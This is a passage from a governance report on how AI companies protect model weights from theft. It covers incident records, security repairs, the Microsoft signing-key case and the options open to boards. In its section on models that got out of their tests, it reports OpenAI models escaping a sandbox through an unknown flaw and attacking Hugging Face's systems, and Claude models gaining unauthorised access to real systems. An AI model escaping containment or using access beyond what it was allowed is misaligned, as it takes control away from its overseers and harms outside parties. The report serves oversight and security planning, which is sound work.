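| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Private information about its technology | OpenAI told staff in April 2023; the press reported it in July 2024 | Indirect |
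| Anthropic's content management system, March 2026 | Information about Mythos Preview before its launch | The information became public | None apparent |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | The source code of Anthropic's coding application | The code became public | None apparent |
| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors, April 2026 | Use of unreleased models | An outside tip | They could use the models but did not take the weights |
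| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack | Depends on what that infrastructure could reach |
| Anthropic's models, reported July 2026 | Real computer systems outside a test | Anthropic investigated after OpenAI's disclosure | Probably none |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | A break-in with the help of Claude | Bug hunters carried it out | Depends on which systems they reached |

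In the 2023 intrusion, the hacker stole research ideas from a system where employees discussed their work. Companies do not store weights in such systems, but the messages often contain passwords, the names of servers and the names of the people who run them, which would help someone plan a theft of weights. The intrusion is weak evidence about OpenAI's security level today, but it shows that disclosure can be slow, because OpenAI's board learned of it more than a year before the public did.

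Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026 were accidents. One came from a wrong setting in its content management system, and the other from a mistaken release of source code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites both, along with the contractors' access in April, as signs of a low baseline of security.

That is partly fair, because publishing a web page and guarding a weights file are different jobs, usually done by different teams, and neither accident tested the controls around the weights. But a wrong setting can also leave a storage folder open or a copy of a model unguarded, and three lapses in two months suggest that Anthropic was making such mistakes fairly often. A director could ask how many wrong settings the security team found last quarter on machines that hold weights, and how long each had been there.

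The September break-in at OpenAI is harder to interpret. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes it as part of a bug-hunting programme. Hackers from a company called Hacktron used Claude, a commercial model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to attack OpenAI. According to Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, Anthropic acknowledged in the documents for its planned stock market listing that researchers had also used its models to exploit flaws at other AI developers.

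"Breaking into ChatGPT" could mean anything from exposing one customer's conversations, which has almost no bearing on weight theft, to controlling the servers that answer customers, which would be extremely serious because each group of those servers holds a complete copy of a model. Hacktron did not have the resources of a state, so if it gained control of those servers, OpenAI was well short of SL3 on that route. OpenAI could still be at SL3 if Hacktron got only into a customer-facing application.

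To find out which it was, OpenAI's directors should ask to see the hackers' report and ask what would have stopped the hackers from getting from the system they reached to the nearest copy of the weights. OpenAI also deserves credit for running a programme that invites friendly hackers to look for flaws, which is how they found this one.

### Models that got out of their tests

According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

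The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. According to Anthropic, they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that they also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

This incident bears more directly on weight security at OpenAI than any other in the table. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker is already inside and has a zero-day, and these models fit that description. They got past the isolation, into internal research systems and out to another company. A human thief who had taken over one of the test machines might have been able to follow the same route.

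The incident doesn't show that a thief would have got the weights out. The models were trying to do well in a hacking test and had no reason to look for the weights, a file of one or two terabytes. They entered part of a research network, but that doesn't show they could have opened the storage where the weights are kept. An egress limit that lets attack commands through might also still stop a transfer that large. OpenAI's directors should ask whether any system the models entered could read the weights, and which alarm went off first.

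Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of how well it protects its weights. The company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during testing. The tests ran in an outside evaluator's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security was not a contributing factor. That seems right, because the models did not have to break out of anything.

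But Anthropic also admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. RAND asks for two independent layers to protect weights even at SL3. The comparison is loose because a test environment is not a weight store, but the case shows that a company with many layers around its most obvious asset can have only one around something it has thought about less.

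Anthropic then paused some tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. When it checked its recent tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems it should not have. It did find that models had taken advantage of various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

OpenAI had to pause again in the autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, which should also help against thieves, because a training cluster with no open internet connection is much harder to steal from. The incident shows that OpenAI still had a gap in the isolation of its research systems two months after the Hugging Face attack.

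### What Anthropic's repairs reveal

A list of recent repairs can reveal a lot about how things stood before them. In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". Among the results, Anthropic lists:

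- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it
- internal services that have to prove their identity to each other
- the retirement of old configurations and shared services
- better monitoring of what happens on each machine.

These improvements are substantial, but they imply that before April, some clusters allowed outgoing traffic by default and more accounts than necessary could reach the weights at any time. Anthropic had declared its ASL-3 standard in force eleven months earlier. Existing limits on how fast data could leave gave the clusters some protection, but a director who had heard in 2025 that the standard was in place might not have guessed how much work remained.

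This is probably better evidence than the December rating, because it comes from people who could see the systems and who gain nothing by exaggerating the earlier weaknesses. It also suggests the company's security was better by the summer than in the spring. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer. It did not publish the conditions or say how many accounts still have standing access.

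### Why no confirmed theft is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents above changes that, and coverage of the December reviews describes theft as a danger, not as something that has happened.

Weights have leaked, however. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. In both cases the company had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to defeat its defences. The public found out because the files appeared online, but an intelligence service that stole weights would take care to keep them secret.

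The public learns of a secret theft only if the company notices an intruder, establishes that the weights were taken, and tells someone who makes it known. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the public learns of one theft in eight.

A short calculation shows how little silence then proves. Let *t* be the chance, before considering the silence, that someone has stolen a company's weights, and *d* the chance that such a theft would be public by now. There are two ways to hear nothing. Either no theft happened, which has probability 1 − *t*, or one happened and stayed secret, which has probability *t*(1 − *d*). The chance that a theft happened, given that nobody has heard of one, is therefore

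*t*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *td*)

Suppose a director starts with a 20% suspicion of theft. If one theft in eight becomes public, the absence of any public report lowers that suspicion only to about 18%. If the thieves are activists who would almost certainly publish the file, so that *d* is 95%, it lowers the suspicion to about 1%. The clean public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model to give it away, but poor evidence about whether spies have stolen one.

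The even chances are invented, but the incidents suggest they are not too pessimistic. An outsider alerted Anthropic to the contractors using its models. Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's models, and Anthropic found its own three cases in an investigation it began only after OpenAI's disclosure. In the Ding case, Google had evidence in its logs for more than 19 months before looking at it.

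Reporting rules do not ensure that the public learns when weights are stolen. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and a report under the EU's Code goes to officials and may never become public. Johnson notes that Anthropic has told investors it may struggle to meet the strict European deadlines for detailed breach reports.

However, one piece of evidence suggests that Chinese companies have not received stolen copies of the American models they were distilling. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, these companies have gone to great trouble to distil the models through millions of ordinary requests, which they would have less reason to do if they had the weights. This does not rule out theft by an intelligence service that keeps the model for its own operations, or by thieves from other countries.

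A board can go beyond the public record by asking when the security team last searched old logs for signs of theft, how far back the logs go, and which copies of the weights the logs don't cover. A team's statement that it has no evidence of theft is much stronger if the team has searched two years of complete logs than if it has only waited for an alarm.

### Why the gap has not closed

Critics and companies offer several explanations, and a board needs to know which apply, because they call for different remedies.

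The leading companies can afford better security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $380 billion for Anthropic in February, and says that the money they raised went mainly into computing power. A large test operation or an inside audit costs around a million dollars. A lack of money can explain a security gap at a small developer, but a gap at either of these two companies mostly reflects how they choose to spend.

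Staff time is scarcer, and few companies would divert as much of it every year as Anthropic did in the spring. To carry out its repairs, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and stopped developing most new features.

Pressure to develop models quickly is probably the most important explanation. Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees reach sensitive material. Mehta notes that such measures could slow the development of models, so each company has a reason to postpone them while its competitors carry on at full pace. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that no government seems about to make companies act, and warns that plans that ignore the effect on staff will lead to more delay.

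Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that it has to balance safety against "commercial objectives, competitive pressures, and stakeholder expectations", and that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses". Lawyers list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, so the general warnings mean little. The second statement is more useful because it describes something the company has already done. A director can ask which gaps it refers to, whether any concerned the weights, and who decided to go ahead.

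Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic was moving about as fast as humanly possible despite the risks it had listed. That overstates Anthropic's pace, since the company stopped features and paused tests. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic had put off its next large pre-training run until at least January 2027. The delay gives the security team a chance to catch up, if management uses it for that.

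Growth makes the problem worse even when the security team works well. Anthropic says its security had to keep pace with its new infrastructure. Suppose a company keeps its weights in ten places, eight of them properly protected. Each quarter the security team brings two more places up to standard, while the company opens three new ones that are not yet protected. After a year, management can report that the number of protected places has doubled from eight to sixteen, even though the number of unprotected ones has tripled from two to six. Because a thief needs only one unprotected place, a board should ask for both numbers.

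Meanwhile, attackers are getting stronger. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. OpenAI has reportedly been hiring from the CIA.

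Hiring such people should help, since they know how states recruit agents and get into buildings, and few software engineers do. But they will need time to change how a company works, and a company whose controls stay the same while attackers improve will drop on RAND's scale. It could meet SL3 in June and fall just short of it by December.

The last explanation is that some of the necessary protection doesn't exist yet, or is beyond a private company. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. This is a good explanation for why nobody has reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024, but a poor excuse for falling short of SL3. A company doesn't need secret intelligence to remove unnecessary access, find its forgotten copies or block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic made progress on removing access and blocking traffic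 within a few months, once its management decided that other work could wait.

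## What cyber-oversight experience from other industries carries over

In spring 2026, Anthropic removed unnecessary access and blocked outgoing traffic by default. This work would be familiar to a director of a bank or a retailer, and experience overseeing it is useful at an AI company. But some of these directors' habits assume that a company can recover from a break-in, and a company cannot take back weights that a thief has copied.

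### What directors learn elsewhere

The standard American guide is NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), now in its fifth edition. NACD is the National Association of Corporate Directors, which has more than 24,000 members. Its six principles tell boards to:

- treat cybersecurity as a strategic risk
- keep track of legal and disclosure duties
- set up oversight and get access to expertise
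- adopt a company-wide framework for managing the risk
- have management measure the risk and report on it
- build resilience and work with other organisations.

Directors ask management to estimate the financial cost of an incident, check the company's insurance every year, review incident rehearsals and hear directly from the CISO. NACD also wants board discussions to move beyond prevention to resilience and recovery. That is sensible for most companies, which will suffer some break-ins whatever they spend, but risky for protecting weights, where almost everything depends on prevention.

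Listed companies in the United States also follow cyber disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. The SEC adopted the rules in July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). A company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. It must also describe each year how its board oversees cyber risk and how management handles it.

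A listed AI company might therefore have to tell investors about a theft of weights that it need not report to California, where the duty to report depends on death or injury. But some thefts that endanger the public may not have to be disclosed to investors. If a thief copies an internal model that earns no money but could help someone design a weapon, the company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that the theft is not material.

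The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose any cybersecurity expertise on their boards, but it dropped this requirement from the final rules, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber security rules without director expertise element* reports that the SEC decided security is mostly management's work and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee it well without specialist knowledge. NACD, which represents directors and so had an interest in the outcome, told Inside Cybersecurity that influencing who sits on a board in this area was "regulatory overreach".

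### Whether expert directors prevent breaches

Fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies disclose a director with cybersecurity experience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025). Few directors seem worried about this lack of expertise. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 73% of directors thought they understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert.

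*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymised conference paper, tests whether companies have fewer breaches when a larger share of their directors have a degree related to information technology. It covers 3,811 US public companies and 428 cyberattacks between 2010 and 2021. When the share of such directors was one percentage point (one standard deviation) higher, companies had 6% fewer phishing attacks (deceptive messages that trick staff), 5.5% fewer attacks through wrong settings and 7.5% fewer cases of unauthorised access. Malicious software attacks and the total number of breaches did not differ significantly.

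These effects are less solid than they look, because only 0.1% of directors in the sample had IT degrees. If a typical board has nine members, about 200 of the 22,106 company-years (one company in one year) had such a director. At the sample's average rates, 200 company-years would be expected to include fewer than one attack of each of the three kinds. The reported effects are about as large as they would be if those companies had suffered no attacks, which could easily happen by chance.

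Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches* used a larger sample of 70,606 company-years and 1,080 breaches. Companies with expert directors or specialised committees mostly had more breaches, probably because many companies add them after an attack. When Frank allowed for lasting differences between companies, those with a cybersecurity committee had fewer breaches. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It found that a chief executive with IT experience, and directors who also sat on technology companies' boards, reduced the chance of a breach in larger firms compared with smaller ones.

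Studies like these can count only the breaches that companies notice and disclose. A more expert board might raise that count by insisting on better detection. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an expert director would help prevent a secret theft of weights.

*Inexpert Supervision*, based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 cybersecurity executives and consultants who support boards, gives a better idea of what expertise changes. It concludes that directors without expertise mostly provide symbolic oversight, even when they make a sincere effort and do the same things as expert directors. They tend to ask "How are we doing?" or whether an attack in the news could happen to their company. Some rely on the CISO to teach them how to oversee the CISO. They are also less able to notice when a CISO leaves out bad news, and less likely to consider this a problem.

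The experts had some self-interest in saying that boards need experts. But the CISOs among them also admitted that CISOs filter their reports, which is unflattering to their profession.

Another research team interviewed more than 75 directors and executives and gave nearly the opposite advice. They think boards should focus on choosing and overseeing good security executives, and hire consultants when they need technical help. One director with a technology background told them that even specialists struggle to keep up. The researchers suggest judging security executives by how clearly they brief the board and how they perform in a real or simulated incident.

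This advice suits directors' skills, but it works only if they can recognise a good CISO. A confident CISO who filters the news may impress a board more than a frank one. An AI company's board probably needs at least one director who can tell when an answer is incomplete, and an outside adviser who does not work for the CISO. The director's background matters too, because someone who spent a career protecting a retailer's payment systems may know a lot about criminals but very little about spies. *How AI Impacts Board Readiness for Oversight of Cybersecurity and AI Risks* (Touhill, Kenyon and Sanna, 2025) also recommends an independent technical adviser on AI, although it is written mainly for companies that buy AI systems.

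### Loss estimates, insurance and backups

Estimates in money work well for common incidents such as ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Many companies have published what an attack cost them. One large retailer expected an attack in 2025 to wipe out a third of its annual profit, according to NACD. Management can use such figures to estimate the cost of an attack, multiply it by the probability of one, based on how often similar companies are attacked, and compare the result with the price of better defences.

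Nobody knows the probability that an AI company's model weights will be stolen. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales. If the chance of a theft is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and if it is 10%, the expected loss is $200 million. The lack of a confirmed theft doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth. Even if ten companies had each gone three years without a theft, the upper bound from the formula for failed attacks would be 9.5% a year, and that bound would be too low if a theft had been kept secret. A director who sees a precise figure for expected loss should ask where the probability came from.

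The board can more usefully calculate how much a security measure must reduce risk to justify its cost. Stronger security that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of this $2 billion loss by 2.5 percentage points. The board can then discuss whether that reduction is plausible. But a board that counts only the company's losses will spend too little, because it leaves out harm to everyone else. If the theft would also do $18 billion of damage to the public, a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points would justify the same spending.

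Insurance has the same limit. A cyber policy may pay for investigators, lawyers and lost income, but it does not retrieve the stolen file or compensate strangers harmed by its misuse. Directors can ask whether the policy covers the lost value of a stolen model and whether it excludes attacks by states. These terms may soon change. In *What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom*, McManus and Pollard (2026) expect insurers to exclude or limit cover for companies that install software fixes only quarterly and test their defences once a year. An insurer's questions can still help the board, because the insurer loses money if ordinary security is poor.

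Backups are the usual defense against ransomware because they let a company restore its files without paying. They would also help an AI company if a saboteur deleted or damaged its weights. But they don't protect against theft, and each backup is another complete copy to guard. A director who asks for more backups, as a good hospital director might, could make theft easier. The board should ask how many backups the company needs to survive sabotage and whether it guards them as strictly as the originals.

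Paying a ransom is also less useful after a theft. A criminal who threatens to publish the weights can promise to delete them, but the company can't check whether any copies remain.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

The best-documented comparison is the intrusion described in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US government and industry experts. A state-linked group used a small, extremely valuable secret belonging to a well-funded company with skilled staff.

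An online service signs each login token with a secret signing key, and other systems accept any token with a valid signature. A thief with the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using tokens signed with a key from 2016 to read email. It got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

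Microsoft should have retired the key long before. It used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but stopped entirely in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts also open business and government accounts.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the security team investigated anyway. Most of the other victims did not have those logs.

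Microsoft then examined 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. Nine months later it still did not know, because it lacked the necessary logs. It mainly suspected a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group got into Microsoft's network through an engineer whose employer Microsoft had bought. The group already controlled the engineer's computer when Microsoft gave the computer access. But Microsoft found no evidence that the two intrusions were connected.

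The reviewers called the intrusion preventable, and they were probably right. However, most of the measures they thought would have stopped it work only after someone has stolen a key. Replacing keys regularly makes a stolen one expire, fixing the flaw limits what it can open, and checking for forged tokens reveals that someone is using it. When Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, the group lost its access almost immediately. None of this works for stolen weights, so an AI company that made the same mistakes would have no chance to limit the damage after the theft.

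The case also shows that management's explanation of an incident can be unreliable. In September 2023, Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation of the theft. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. It told the reviewers that the errors were "not material". The reviewers disagreed, because customers needed to know that attackers might still be able to get in the same way. After any theft, directors should ask which parts of the explanation the company has evidence for and which are guesses.

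The Cyber Safety Review Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It recommended that the chief executive and the board of directors publish a reform plan with specific deadlines and hold senior leaders responsible for meeting them. It also suggested delaying new features until security had improved substantially, as Anthropic did in 2026.

But directors never hear about decisions like the one to stop replacing keys. It probably looked like a sensible way to avoid another outage, and the company then failed to finish the automatic system that should have taken over. An AI company's board can ask for a list of every security routine the company has suspended to keep something else running, with the date each will resume.

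### Lessons from industries that guard secrets

Directors may also have experience in industries that protect secrets from states. An AI company can learn from each of them, but none has had to protect anything quite like model weights.

| Industry | What an AI company can borrow | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Vetted staff, guarded buildings, tests by government teams | Clearance is slow, and many AI researchers are not citizens |
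| Intelligence | Dividing secrets so that few people know all of them | Researchers need to combine ideas, and customers use the model all day |
| Chip design | Protecting files that engineers need for their daily work | A stolen design is useless without a factory, but a thief can rent chips to run weights |
| Cloud key management | Isolated storage and a record of every use | Keys are tiny and replaceable |

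Thiergart thinks AI companies should reuse government methods where they can, but points out several that don't fit. US security clearances take too long for the industry, and the companies could not replace all their foreign researchers. Many data centres are in remote places, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside them. These are informal judgements from May 2025.

Defence and intelligence also have a worse security record than their reputation suggests, as the breaches at US intelligence agencies show. A director from either field may understand unusually well how states recruit insiders, which is valuable, but a proposal to copy a government programme still needs evidence that the programme works and that researchers could tolerate it.

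Chip designers face a problem closer to an AI company's, because their engineers have to open the valuable files every day. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google show how hard it is to protect documents from someone who is allowed to read them. But Ding would have needed engineers, suppliers and a chip manufacturer to turn the documents into a working machine. A thief with a complete copy of the weights already has a finished product, so an AI company has less time to respond than a chip designer.

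Cloud key management is the closest match. The leading companies have improved it a great deal since 2009, when a Chinese hacking campaign hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google now records most credentials when it issues them, so it can recognise a forgery. Amazon derives keys that approve only a specific action, and Oracle gives each customer a separate key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that each measure it recommended was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, so Microsoft could not argue that the measures were impractical.

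The reviewers recommend logging all access to the most sensitive keys and keeping the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. An AI company could do the same for weights, but it should count the two years from when a model stops being worth stealing, not from when it leaves the market. It can also encrypt each stored copy with a different key, so that a thief who obtains one key can open only one copy.

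The main difference between cryptographic keys and model weights is that a key can stay inside a small sealed device that signs tokens without revealing it, which is not yet possible for weights. A cloud company can also limit the damage from a theft by giving each customer a separate key, but an AI company can't divide a model among its customers this way. Until someone builds a sealed device large enough to run a frontier model, directors should be sceptical if management says it protects weights "like cryptographic keys".

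### How far ordinary good practice goes

Many security professionals think that companies should worry less about exotic attacks and do the ordinary work properly. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them responding to AI models that had broken out of their tests. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said that companies can monitor AI agents, restrict what they may do and watch for unusual behaviour. He accepted that this would sacrifice some speed and capability, but called that a familiar trade-off in security.

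Good evidence supports this view. Many of the criminals in Anthropic's reports looked for exposed passwords and unpatched systems. States use simple methods too. As soon as Storm-0558 lost the signing key, it tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing. A state has no reason to use an expensive zero-day against a company when it can get in through an old account that was left open.

The argument is weak because it relies on the number of attacks stopped. A retailer that stops 99% of attacks has done well because it can usually recover from the rest, but an AI company with the same record may still lose its weights to the remaining 1%, which probably includes attacks by the most capable attackers. Ordinary security practice also does little against an employee whom a foreign intelligence service planted years ago, or a flaw hidden in a trusted supplier's chip.

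Johnson also quotes Matt Tait, formerly of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Tait sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need extremely expensive machines that exist only in data centres. This offers some reassurance about a model escaping by itself, but much less about theft, because a thief could rent such machines.

The advocates of ordinary security practice are right about what most companies should do first, but a company that wants to stop states from stealing its model weights will have to do more. It must also start some of the harder work early, because secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to prepare. In the meantime, five habits from other industries are worth bringing to an AI company, with some changes.

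Banks limit who can move large sums and require a second person to approve the biggest transfers. A director who has overseen such controls can ask the same questions about model weights. But an AI company should be stricter about who can copy a model than a bank is about who can send money, because a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, while stolen weights can't be reliably taken back.

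McManus and Pollard report that Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 2,000 previously unknown critical flaws in seven weeks, and argue that periodic patching is now obsolete. Pollard's firm advises companies on digital risk, so it benefits if boards agree, but faster discovery of flaws does leave less time to fix them. Directors should ask how long the company takes to install an urgent fix on machines that can reach the weights. A company-wide average could hide long delays on a training cluster that staff are reluctant to restart.

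**Supplier checks.** Directors in other industries already ask whether suppliers meet the company's security standards. At an AI company, they should ask the same about any business the company buys. The engineer's computer in the Microsoft case came with an acquisition, and the Cyber Safety Review Board warns that attackers may target a small company after a deal to buy it becomes public but before the deal closes. An AI company that buys a start-up for its researchers should check the researchers' computers before connecting them to its own systems.

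**Incident drills.** A ransomware drill usually tests how quickly a company can restore its systems. A drill for weight theft should start while the file is still leaving, because that is the company's last chance to prevent the loss. Someone must have the authority to cut the connection at any hour, even if doing so takes the service offline and the alarm turns out to be false. The second half of the drill should assume that the thief has a complete copy. Executives then have to decide which governments and partners to warn, and what to tell the public while it is still unclear how the theft happened.

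NACD recommends that boards get unfiltered reports directly from the CISO. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 95% of CISOs regularly update their boards, but many directors mainly listen. Directors of an AI company should meet the CISO without the chief executive or the head of research present, and ask which security request management most recently refused.

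## Decisions open to a board when protection falls short

When a CISO tells the board about the most recent security request that management refused, the directors have to decide whether to overrule management. They face a similar decision if a red team or an auditor finds that someone could probably steal the weights. Asking management to improve security is not enough if the budget, the release dates and the number of copies of the weights all stay the same.

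### Seven choices and their costs

| Choice | Effect on theft | Main cost | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund faster work | Closes known gaps | Money and engineers' time | Months for ordinary controls, years for buildings and chips |
| Cut copies and sites | Leaves fewer places to steal from | Lost capacity and revenue | Weeks or months |
| Restrict internal use | Lets fewer people and AI agents reach the weights | Slower research | Days or weeks |
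| Delay training or release | Postpones a more valuable target, or keeps it in fewer places | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals | At once |
| Seek government help | Adds intelligence, testing and vetting | Some loss of independence | Months or years |
| Disclose the gap | None directly, but others can prepare | Embarrassment and perhaps lost customers | Indirectly |
| Accept the risk | None | Whatever harm a theft causes | Never |

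In 2024 RAND listed the most urgent measures and thought companies could finish most of them within about a year if they made them a priority. They include keeping the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and hiring outside red teams. More than two years later, a director can ask which of these the company has not finished. The board can approve any missing funds at the same meeting, but if the obstacle is engineers' time, it has to decide which product or research project will wait.

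RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next. But RAND (2024) says that a company that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to start the slowest measures early. This exception fits a company that is around SL3 and expects to need SL5. Management's wish to finish SL3 first is therefore a poor reason for the board to delay planning a secure building.

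Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A board can ask management which projects would stop if only 30 people had access. If very few would, the disagreement hardly matters for that company.

Delaying a release keeps copies out of partners' data centres, but a thief can still take the finished model from a research cluster. Only a delay in training keeps the more valuable model from existing. Short delays may set a company back less than management fears. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn, and two months later the newsletter *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The same would not hold for a pause of a year or more.

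Government help is worth requesting early because it may be slow to arrive. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies access to government vetting, testing and intelligence, but they rate the security gained from purely voluntary cooperation as low. Nevo proposes small government-backed secure facilities that could take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovers only after training how dangerous a theft would be. These facilities have not been built, so a board can't rely on them.

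ailabwatch wants companies to say publicly what security they would adopt if they had no competitors, and to admit it when they fall short. A company can do this by naming the attackers it can't stop, without listing the weak controls that would help them. It can tell governments more. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise when AI speeds up their research.

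If the board accepts the risk, it should record the decision in terms that could later prove wrong. An imaginary board might write:

> We will continue training the next model, although our outside testers think a foreign state could probably steal it with a routine operation. We accept this risk until 31 March 2027 because we expect the model to add little to what downloadable models can already do in biology and hacking. If tests during training show otherwise, management will stop the run until the board has met. We attach the reasons of the two directors who voted against.

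This record includes an end date, a testable reason and an event that would stop the run. Without these, accepted risks tend to stay accepted because nobody puts them back on the agenda.

### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

| Source | Time | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Perhaps five years for the critical measures | No estimate | Expert interviews; five years is only an example |
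| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Perhaps five years | About a third of an AI company's budget | RAND's work for the time; the speaker's guess for the money |
| ailabwatch | At least a couple of years, unless cost is no object | "Very costly" | Conversations with security specialists |
| Nevo | Years, with a coordinated government effort over the next two to three | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | A policy proposal with no breakdown |
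| Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch on | No estimate | A target |

None of these figures is firm, and they are not fully independent. Nevo led RAND's study, the talk takes its five-year figure from RAND, and Thiergart and colleagues start from RAND's definition of SL5. The figures' rough agreement on the time is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

The two cost figures measure different things. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, a third of the budget would be $10 billion. Nevo's tens of billions would pay for government-owned data centres run with private partners. Some of that money would presumably buy buildings and equipment that AI companies need anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much lower. Neither figure accounts for slower research, which is the main drawback according to ailabwatch.

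Even a rough estimate can show a board how waiting prolongs the period of weaker security. Suppose preparation takes three years and switching on the protections takes another six months. A company that starts in January 2027 would reach SL5 in the middle of 2030. If it waits until a model clearly needs SL5, say in January 2028, it would have to protect that model with weaker security until the middle of 2031.

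In 2025, Thiergart described a goal of making SL5 possible within three years, but warned that human-level AI might be less than two years away. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

A board has good reason to pay now for the option of SL5, even if it doubts it will ever use it. ailabwatch suggests starting with work that AI won't speed up much. Secure buildings and staff vetting are good candidates, since AI may soon be able to do much of the code review but can't speed up construction in the same way. Chips are another, because Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop and that a company can't influence a chip's design after the manufacturer has settled it.

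### Whether to secure first or build first

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that American companies should not advance the frontier of AI capabilities until they can withstand state hackers. The companies often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but their speed also helps China if it can steal their models. A theft would do the most damage once a model can do AI research better than people, because the company would lose the lead it needs to slow down and make the model safe.

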